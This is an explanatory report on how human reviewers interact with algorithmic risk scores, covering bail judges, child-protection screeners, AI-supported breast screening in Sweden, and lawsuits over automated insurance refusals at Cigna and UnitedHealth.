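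Sargeant and colleagues recommend that organisations record each prediction's entropy, whether a flag appeared, and why the reviewer agreed or disagreed. A lender could use these records to compare overrides in flagged and unflagged cases, but it could not tell whether the flags had caused them, because uncertain cases differ from clear ones in other ways. It could test this by hiding the flag in a random half of the uncertain cases and comparing overrides in the two halves. The test would take months instead of years, because the lender would need only its officers' decisions and would not have to wait to see who repaid.

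## When experts overrule the score: bail judges and child-protection screeners

Bail courts don't learn how the defendants they detain would have behaved if released, just as lenders don't learn whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid. But some courts assign judges to defendants almost at random, which lets researchers estimate the missing outcomes and compare the judges with the software.

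*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023, since published in the *Review of Economic Studies*) compares bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city with the risk algorithm whose advice they could override. It estimates that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10 percent did better.

### Bail decisions in one city

A bail judge decides whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail. In this city, judges' only legal aim was to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ended. Judges could consider only facts about a defendant that were relevant to the risk of misconduct.

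For each defendant, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm calculated them from factors such as age, criminal record and current charges. It recommended jail for the roughly 16 percent of defendants who scored 6 for risk of a new arrest and release for everyone else, often with regular check-ins.

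The report also listed facts the algorithm did not use, such as the details of the charge, whether the defendant had a home and a telephone, and any warning from a pretrial officer (for example, that the defendant had threatened a witness). Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing, which was by video link and generally lasted less than five minutes. The report therefore shows most of what a judge knew.

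Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges detained 12 percent of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

### Comparing a judge with the algorithm

The records show misconduct only for defendants who were released. Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if freed, so the algorithm's performance can't be fully measured if it would have released some of them.

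Judges also differ in how strict they are. One who jails half of all defendants will probably have fewer new crimes to answer for than one who jails a tenth, without being any better at judging risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

Δ = *M* − *A*(*r*)

Here *r* is the share of defendants the judge releases, and *M* is the share of those released who go on to commit misconduct. *A*(*r*) is the share of released defendants who would commit misconduct if the algorithm released the same proportion, starting with the lowest scores. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 13 of them commit misconduct. If 11 of the 80 lowest-scoring defendants would have committed misconduct, Δ is 2.5 percentage points, and the judge's choices were worse than the algorithm's. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does but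 releases more of them has a Δ of zero.

To estimate *A*(*r*), the researchers used the court's rota. About 60 judges covered it day and night in shifts, so the judge a defendant got depended mostly on when the arrest happened, and judges on comparable shifts saw a similar mix of defendants. If one judge had released everybody, no outcomes would have been missing, and that judge's misconduct rate would have been the rate for all defendants. No judge did, but some released more than 95 percent. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against their misconduct rate, drew a straight line through the points and extended it to 100 percent. They estimated that 14.7 percent of defendants would commit misconduct if the court released everyone. They then repeated the method for only the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, which gave 13.8 percent, and used other cut-offs to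 estimate the rest of the curve.

### How the judges did

Defendants released by the judges had a misconduct rate on average 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. Out of every 1,000 defendants, judges released about 830, and about 132 of those committed misconduct, roughly 20 more than if the court had released the 830 with the lowest scores. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than if they had released the same number of people at random.

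Both shares are estimates adjusted for chance, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way for the 90 percent and about 28 points for the 70 percent. Both also depend on extending the line to defendants whom the judges detained. Without that extension, assuming only that somewhere between none and all of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. A more cautious estimate, which extends the line only as far as the most lenient actual judge, still puts the share at 87 percent or more.

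The figures imply that detained defendants were less risky than released ones, which looks odd. Among released defendants, 15.9 percent committed misconduct, but only 14.7 percent of all defendants would have done so if released. The implied rate for detained defendants is roughly 9 percent, although an error of one percentage point in the 14.7 percent figure would move it by about six points.

Cash bail, which the algorithm never recommends, may explain part of the gap between the judges and the algorithm. The study counts a defendant as detained if he stays in jail because he cannot pay. A judge who sets the same bail for two people may end up releasing a risky defendant who has savings and jailing a safer one who has none. She then does badly in the comparison because she misjudged what they could afford, even if she judged both risks correctly.

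### What set the better judges apart

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores and records. Years of experience, sex, race, political party and legal training did not distinguish them either. Police work was the only background that did, with former law-enforcement officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

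Angelova and colleagues then built models that imitated the decisions of the better and weaker judges using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two models performed almost identically, but the better judges did better than their model and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore seems to come from how judges used information the algorithm lacked.

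The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted much. They were more willing than the better judges to release people with a pretrial officer's warning on file, which did predict misconduct. They also overreacted to dramatic cases. After a hearing for a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants was an average of 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, reports that the drop was largest two shifts after the hearing, at about 12 points. The better judges showed no such drop.

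The better judges set cash bail less often and more often required supervision, addiction treatment or no contact with a victim. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better judges gave more weight than the weaker ones to mental health, substance abuse and what a defendant could pay, and less weight to race.

If supervision or treatment itself prevents misconduct, the better judges may, through these habits, have lowered the risk as well as predicted it more accurately. The comparison treats each decision as either release or detention, so it cannot fully separate these two effects. The benefit to the public is the same either way, but if supervision or treatment contributed, a court that wanted the same results would have to pay for it, since training judges to predict better would not be enough.

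### The randomised trial in Wisconsin

The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School ran a randomised trial of a different score in Dane County, Wisconsin. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. Court officers called commissioners choose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which lets the defendant go without paying. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, commissioners received the score in a randomly selected half of hearings.

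PBS Wisconsin reported on one hearing where the prosecution wanted $300 bail for a man who had three pending cases and had missed a court date. His lawyer asked for a signature bond. The officer said it was "a close call" and followed the score, which favoured release.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data. Their earlier version of the paper gives the pattern of agreement in full:

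| Score's recommendation and judge's decision | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Score cash bail, judge signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Score signature bond, judge cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Seeing the score reduced disagreement from about 30 to 25 percent of cases. It affected which defendants had to post cash bail more than how many did. Judges required cash bail in about a quarter of cases whether or not they saw the score, although the score recommended it in more than a third.

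Random assignment also helps with the missing outcomes. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants, and in each half the same unknown number, say 750, would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If judges without the score give signature bonds to 600 of those people and judges with the score give them to 620, then 150 people in the first half and 130 in the second have to post bail unnecessarily. The difference is 20 whether the unknown number is 750 or 800, so researchers can measure the score's effect on mistakes without knowing how many mistakes judges make in total.

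Using this reasoning, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy. Following the score alone would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did. The unaided judge was clearly preferable to the score alone if unnecessary bail counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ended in a new arrest. At the lower weightings they tried, neither was clearly better. In an earlier version of the paper, the judge's advantage was clearer for violent crime. Llama 3, a language model, was also harsher than the judge, but this is weak evidence about current systems because it was a 2024 model that was given only the facts behind the score.

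An earlier analysis by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found that the score had little overall effect on judges' decisions. There were some signs that it made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the final results. Commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants with a new-crime score of 5, for example, 45 percent received a signature bond when the score was available and 58 percent when it was not. But the score made no significant difference to new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. New crimes occurred in 28 percent of cases with the score and 27 percent without it. The county did not wait for these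 results, and announced in a memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), that it would start printing the score for all eligible defendants in custody in January 2020.

### Why the two bail studies disagree

Humans appeared to do worse than the algorithm in one place and better in the other, partly because the studies made different comparisons. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, distinguishes how well a score predicts, whether it predicts better than an unaided judge, and whether judges decide better when they see it. The Wisconsin trial directly tests the last. The city study instead compares judges who have the score with the score alone.

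The studies also treat strictness differently. Angelova and colleagues adjust the algorithm to release as many people as each judge does, so the comparison depends only on which people are released. Ben-Michael and colleagues test the Wisconsin recommendation without adjusting it, and it was stricter than the judge. A strict rule will produce more unnecessary bail than a lenient judge even if it ranks defendants well. The Wisconsin result is therefore a good reason not to let that recommendation decide cases, but it does not show that the judge was better at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

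The scores were probably not equally good either. The city had built its own tool, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times. In Dane County, people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones, and Danser and colleagues think this is one likely reason the score had no effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that measured how well they rank people by risk. The results ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At that level of accuracy, a judge with better information could improve considerably on a score, but a judge with worse judgment could also make the decisions considerably less accurate.

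The Wisconsin officers may have had that better information, since they could hear a prosecutor and a defence lawyer argue about the defendant, while the city's judges mostly decided from a report before anyone spoke. The trial's results are also averages across judges, so a mixture of good and bad judges could produce the same lack of effect.

Danser and colleagues also suggest that bail itself has little effect on what defendants do. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would behave differently depending on whether they had to post bail. If so, even a perfect score could hardly have reduced crime or missed hearings. The researchers call both explanations their best guesses.

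### Advice in marginal cases and over time

A recommendation can influence a judge separately from the information behind it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright's explanation is that recommendations change how much blame judges risk. A judge who releases someone against the recommendation may be blamed if that person commits a crime, whereas a judge who followed it can cite it in their defense. There was a similar effect in the mid-Atlantic city, where the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the threshold where the recommendation switched from release to detention, although defendants just above and just below it posed almost the same risk.

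A judge may agree with a recommendation because it is persuasive or because agreeing is safe. The record looks the same either way, which makes override rates even harder to interpret. When agreeing is the safe choice, whoever sets the cut-off also has considerable influence over close cases, even though a judge formally decides each one.

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that after Virginia introduced a risk score for felony sentencing, judges at first gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but seemed to use the scores less over time. A trial of a score that lasts a few months could therefore overstate its long-term effect on decisions. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and racial disparities grew in the courts that appeared to use the scores most. Looking at the research as a whole, Dyevre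 and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

Bail records rarely show when a score is wrong, but a computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to identify wrong scores in child-protection cases. Staff on the county's child-protection hotline, known as screeners, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20 that predicts whether a child will be reported again or removed from home. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the system labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and screeners need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

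For some time, the system's live database queries wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's history, so the model gave screeners some scores that were too low and others that were too high. Most were close to the correct figure, but some were far off. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate, leaving 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

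The screeners paid some attention to the tool. They investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different ones afterward. Among reports whose recalculated scores warranted the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

The screeners also departed from the tool more often when it was wrong. They investigated 66 percent of all reports that carried the mandatory label, but only 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. When a report should have had the mandatory label, they were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

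The screeners were better at noticing when a score was too low than when it was too high. Except among the highest scores, they investigated reports with inflated scores about as often as reports with correct ones, so human review did little to protect families whose scores were moderately too high.

### What the screeners could see, and what the study cannot show

The screeners had heard the call and could open the county's records on the family, including hundreds of items on welfare history, criminal justice and other services. When the model received a false zero for a family's past involvement with child protection, the records still showed the correct history. Most importantly, the staff had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later, who have always worked with a score, would do as well. They also note that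 the tool did not show reasons for its scores. A list of the model's inputs might have exposed the false zeros or persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the records.

This account of how review can work is plausible, but the study does not prove that screeners recognised any score as faulty. They may have formed a view from the file and given the score only some weight. That would produce the same pattern, because the recalculated score came from the same records, and it would still have protected children from the fault. But an agency that took the study as proof that staff can spot bad scores might feel safe restricting their access to the records, even though reading those records is probably what protected the children.

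The recalculated score is also an imperfect standard. Some of the mismatch arose because information changed as a case developed, for instance when the county identified a different person as the suspected abuser. And agreement with the recalculated score shows only that a screener matched the model, which can be wrong about a child.

De-Arteaga and colleagues had one check that did not depend on the score. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether to open a case for the family. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15 percent of the rest. The screeners had picked out families that a colleague who visited them also thought needed services. But opening a case is another decision by the same agency, and it does not show whether the child was in danger or better off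 afterwards. Reports that nobody investigated have no such check. The study therefore cannot show how many children came to harm because a screener closed a report, or how many families went through an investigation they did not need.

In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues examined four years of decisions on the Allegheny hotline. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose reports led to an investigation would have been 20 percent. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9 percent. Interviews suggested that they did this by considering the whole situation and allowing for factors the algorithm left out. As in the fault study, reviewers changed the result, but a smaller gap is not in itself evidence that each decision was right.

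Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills measured children's welfare more directly, using hospital records in a randomised trial in Colorado. They gave child-protection workers a similar score for some reports and withheld it for others. Fewer children ended up in hospital with injuries when workers had the score. Hospital records are a better measure than the agency's own later decisions, though they miss neglect and untreated harm. The trial supports giving trained workers a score, but it did not test basing decisions on the score alone.

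### Correct decisions when the law has several aims

In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues could tell when a judge's decision was worse because the city's law named one aim and the courts recorded whether defendants met it. Judges might still have pursued other aims, so the researchers tested several. They counted only violent crimes, and then weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, which left 91 percent of judges performing worse than the algorithm. They also checked whether weaker judges were giving up accuracy for racial fairness. About a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants of equal risk, but the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer.

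Sentencing is different because a judge may legitimately consider punishment, deterrence and how blameworthy the person is. Young people reoffend more, so risk scores rate them higher, but many judges see youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges often showed leniency to young defendants with high scores. Those overrides look like mistakes if judged only as predictions, but the judge may have understood the risk and still decided that a 19-year-old deserved a shorter sentence.

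Child-protection screeners similarly must consider what the caller reported, whether someone has recently investigated the family, and how many investigations the agency can carry out. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore do not treat every departure from the score as a sign of distrust. The score also predicts removal from home, which depends on the decisions of officials and courts as well as on danger to the child. If officials have removed children from poor families too readily, a screener may be right to override a high score even if doing so lowers the measured accuracy.

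A judge who is bad at assessing risk can excuse any override afterwards by citing another aim, such as mercy. Courts can limit this by asking reviewers to record whether they disagree with the prediction or accept it but give priority to something else. If a judge writes that a defendant is less risky than the score suggests, others can check that claim against later outcomes. Outcomes can't test a judgment that a risky defendant deserves leniency, but an appeal court or the public can debate the reason for it.

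Even with a single aim, someone must decide how much misconduct to accept. According to the city estimates, releasing all 1,000 defendants would allow about 170 more people to await trial at home, but would lead to about 147 cases of misconduct instead of 132. The misconduct rate among released defendants would still fall. Accuracy measures cannot determine whether this tradeoff is worthwhile.

### Finding good reviewers in advance

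If one judge in ten can improve on the algorithm, a court might want to let only those judges override it, or send them the cases that are hardest for the software. The learning-to-defer methods developed for this purpose require information about how accurate each reviewer is, but the evidence suggests that reviewers' skill, though real, is hard to measure.

Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, for the 54 judges with at least 100 cases in each. A judge whose misconduct rate was one point worse than the algorithm's in the first half was on average about 0.7 points worse in the second. If the differences had been due to luck alone, the first half would not have predicted the second. The estimate has a margin of error of about half a point either way, but past performance was more informative than almost anything on a judge's CV.

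Measuring one person's performance takes many cases, however. To distinguish a judge with a 16 percent misconduct rate from an algorithm with a 13.5 percent rate, at the usual level of confidence, a court would need outcomes for roughly 900 released defendants. The judges in the study averaged about 610 cases each, and not all of those defendants were released. The researchers can therefore estimate that about 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm, but they cannot reliably say which ones. If a court promoted the six of its 62 judges who appeared to perform best, some of them would probably have been lucky.

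A court also cannot rely on override rates to decide which judges to trust, because those rates did not separate good judges from bad ones in the city. In a study of companies that used a test to screen job applicants, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found that managers who overrode the test more often ended up with worse hires. But a rule against frequent overriders would also have restricted some of the city's best judges.

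Training may be more practical than selection. Angelova and colleagues suggest telling judges not to consider race and to ask what defendants can pay before setting bail. They also suggest regular feedback about released defendants who later committed misconduct. This feedback would be biased, because judges would hear about the releases that went wrong but never about the detained people who would have been safe to release. Judges who already overreact to one violent case might become stricter without becoming more accurate. Reporting successful releases too, including those made against the algorithm's advice, would give them a fairer picture.

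Any such measurement also depends on how cases are assigned to reviewers. The city's rota gave judges similar defendants, but many offices send difficult cases to their most experienced staff. The best reviewer there could have the worst record, and managers who compared raw results would take the hard cases away from the person most able to decide them.

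## Doctors as reviewers: breast screening and insurance refusals

A comparison of reviewers is fair only if neither they nor their managers choose who gets the easy cases. To prevent this, a large breast-screening trial in Sweden used a computer to randomly assign each woman to one of two screening procedures. Before every session, the radiologists (doctors who interpret medical images) rolled a die to find out which procedure they would work under.

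The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) enrolled 105,934 women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan.

### One radiologist or two

The AI system, a commercial product called Transpara, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2 percent of the scans. The software determined only how many radiologists read each scan, and never cleared a woman or called her back for tests by itself. This is more cautious than forms of referral in which a system decides the clear cases alone.

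The radiologists could see the score as they read each scan. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists had instructions to look at the images before switching on the marks. They could take an unclear scan to a meeting where two of them decided together, and did so with just under 4 percent of scans in both groups.

Showing people a score before they decide can bias them, and Lång, Josefsson and colleagues wanted to use that bias. In their 2023 safety analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, they reasoned that radiologists will raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring mammograms if they know cancer is rare among them, and will miss fewer cancers on high-scoring ones if they know it is common there.

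The radiologists used their own judgment as well as the software's ratings. The software flagged about 1 percent of scans as the riskiest, and the radiologists were instructed to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9 percent of them, according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

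### What the trial found

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the main result, which concerns interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers between two screenings, or within two years of the last one. The earlier screening either missed them or took place before they were visible.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
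|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20 percent more interval cancers in this group. They observed 12 percent fewer, with a margin of error from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial therefore shows that the new procedure was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

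The extra cancers found at screening are also hard to interpret. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, yet the published rates imply that doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared later. Most of the remaining 65 would probably have stayed hidden for at least two years. Finding them early may save lives, but the trial has not measured deaths, and some of these cancers might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, and the AI group had no more of the low-grade, non-invasive kind that is least likely to become dangerous.

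The trial also didn't test the sorting separately. Doctors in the AI group also had the scores and the marks on suspicious spots, which may account for most of the extra cancers found. An agency that copied only the sorting would remove the second reviewer from most cases without giving the first any help.

All the radiologists worked at one centre, and most were experienced. A much larger trial has begun in England, where nearly 700,000 women are due to take part over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

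### Why the radiologists' errors could be counted

The radiologists looked at the same images as the software and could also act on information it did not have, such as a lump the woman had noticed. About 15 percent of recalls in the AI group were for reported symptoms. The trial allowed only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging to read scans alone.

If a radiologist recalled a woman, further examination, with a biopsy where needed, showed whether she had cancer. If the radiologist cleared her, the regional cancer registry would record any cancer found within two years. Unlike a lender or a bail court, the screening programme therefore had some evidence of whether each decision was right, although it could still miss a slow-growing tumour that nobody had found after two years.

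The comparison group made it possible to judge these outcomes, such as the rate of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women. Before the trial started, the researchers also set a safety limit that allowed them to halt it if the AI group's detection rate fell to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, against a usual rate of about 5. When they checked after 80,000 women had enrolled, the rate was 6.1 per 1,000.

### Refusals signed in bulk at Cigna

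Doctors also review automated decisions for American health insurers, where the software may recommend that the patient pay the bill. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, signed such refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

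The system, called PXDX, compares the treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna accepts it. According to former employees, claims that did not match went to a doctor for an electronic signature. One former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 took about ten seconds. Company documents showed more than 300,000 refusals over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Alan Muney, who led the team that built the system, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

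Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and does not prevent anyone from getting care because the treatment has already taken place.

Both descriptions could be partly true, since the same list can approve matching claims and reject the others. But the documents suggest that Cigna also used the list to stop paying for some treatments. Reviewing a small claim properly could cost more than the claim was worth, so Cigna had paid many of them without review. In 2014 it was paying every claim for a test for nerve damage, and it considered adding the test to the list. It estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million, and it added the test. In effect, Cigna went from paying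 for the test without review to refusing claims for it without review, with a doctor's signature that made the refusal look like a medical judgment.

In one case, a doctor ordered a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, himself a physician, who had bone pain. The test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay because it considered the test medically unnecessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. The second doctor relied on the medical records and still decided poorly, so reading a patient's records does not guarantee a sensible review.

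### What the time per case shows

Lång and colleagues assumed that a radiologist reads about 50 scans an hour, or one every 72 seconds. One Cigna doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. That would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds per claim, but more than 2,400 hours, or over a year of full-time work, at 72 seconds per claim.

The comparison is rough, because the Swedish figure is an assumption and a claim for a blood test may be simpler to review than a scan. But nobody can open a patient's file, read it and check it against a coverage policy in 1.2 seconds. If a claim is so clear that a second is enough, the doctor adds nothing and the decision is effectively automated.

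An average review time can still mislead. A doctor who studied one claim in a hundred for two minutes and signed the other 99 unread would also average 1.2 seconds per claim. A regulator would learn more from the time spent on each claim, and more still from whether the doctor opened the file. But a longer time doesn't prove that anyone thought about the case, and a minimum review time would only encourage staff to leave files open. A regulator could instead add some claims that it knows the software wrongly rejected to the doctors' queue and count how many they catch.

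High agreement with the software would not show that a radiologist reviews scans carefully either. Among the first 80,000 women in the Swedish trial, radiologists found six cancers in 30,464 scans with scores of 1 to 7. A radiologist who cleared all of those scans without looking would have been right almost every time but would have missed the six cancers.

### The lawsuits against Cigna

In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in federal court in California. In the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), they allege that Cigna's doctors used PXDX to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the patients' claims broke federal benefits law and that PXDX is an "algorithm".

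Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to continue in March 2025. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), some plaintiffs may argue that Cigna breached its duties to plan members and competed unfairly, given its own requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care is needed. He dismissed the direct claims for unpaid benefits and three of the six plaintiffs' remaining claims. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Cigna had disputed in a sworn statement that PXDX was behind their refusals. Patients who receive only a signed letter can hardly tell whether software or a doctor refused them, so they can't easily know whether they have a case.

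The ruling dealt with what the plaintiffs may try to prove and made no finding about how Cigna's doctors worked. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Both sides proposed 29 October for the plaintiffs' request to represent other patients. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

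### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

The dispute at UnitedHealth involves nH Predict, a tool built by its subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with about six million others to estimate how many days of care they will need after leaving hospital. Gene Lokken, aged 91, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, and his estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in November 2023.

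Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted days. For a 20-day stay, that is less than five hours. Staff who missed the target reportedly risked discipline. Such a rule would make a clinician's review nearly useless, because the clinicians who used their own judgment most would be the most likely to be disciplined. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps plan care and does not make coverage decisions.

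News reports often say that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticizes the industry, explains that this figure comes from the complaint and refers to the share of challenged refusals that were eventually reversed. The complaint also says that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. If both numbers are right, appeals reversed about 18 refusals per 10,000, and nobody knows how many of the other 9,982 were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some win because they send in a missing record, so the true error rate could be far below 90 percent.

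Potter reports that private Medicare plans, which run the federal insurance for older and disabled people, refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 percent of these refusals and won more than 80 percent of the appeals, so about one refusal in ten was reversed. These broader figures also don't show how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong. To find out, an insurer would have to re-examine a random sample of them, much as Michigan eventually re-examined the fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

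In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota let the plaintiffs pursue claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which said clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. He dismissed most of the other claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. UnitedHealth has since had to hand over internal information, but the court has not found that nH Predict decided anyone's coverage. Humana, another insurer that used the tool, faces a similar lawsuit.

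### Rules that require a clinician

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, aims to prevent such refusals by barring software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Insurers may still use software, but it may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients.

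The Act sets no minimum time for a review. A doctor who signs refusals in batches without seeing each patient's history would probably violate the Act's requirement to consider that history, but a regulator would need the insurer's logs to find out. The state also has little power over private Medicare plans or employers that pay for their workers' care themselves, because federal law governs both.

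Federal rules for private Medicare plans similarly require a physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise to review a refusal based on medical necessity. In 2024, Medicare officials added that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending a patient's rehabilitation. The plaintiffs say nH Predict's predictions were used in this way.

Older state rules can have similar effects. Maryland requires insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible when evaluating cases. Its regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to comply.

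Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely requires advance approval for treatment. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to screen requests for selected treatments that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. Software can help approve a request, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one. The doctor who made the request can then resubmit it.

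The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves, adjusted for quality measures. This is the weakest part of the design, because the clinicians who are supposed to correct the software work for a business that earns more when they refuse. To find out whether the refusals were right, Medicare would need independent doctors to re-examine a random sample.

### What a court or agency could copy

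An agency could copy the random comparison most directly, by sending a random half of its routine claims to one caseworker assisted by software and the other half through its usual procedure. The Swedish researchers needed 100,000 women because interval cancers are rare, but if one benefit decision in ten is wrong, a trial with several thousand claims could detect a serious rise in errors. The agency could also commit in advance to stopping the trial if a random re-check found that more than a set share of refusals were wrong.

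It could also use the score to add scrutiny where a mistake would do most harm. In Michigan, for example, a second examiner could have reviewed the file for every proposed finding of fraud before seeing the first examiner's conclusion. That would go further than the Swedish trial, where the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment. Joint meetings for unclear cases would be easy to introduce, though the Swedish meetings worked among experienced colleagues with no stake in the answer.

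Law has no general equivalent of biopsies and cancer registries, but some legal decisions depend on facts that later evidence can settle, such as whether a claimant worked in a given week. The harm from a decision may also be measurable. A trial could compare how many patients return to hospital after their insurer stops paying for rehabilitation, even if that does not settle what their contracts entitled them to.

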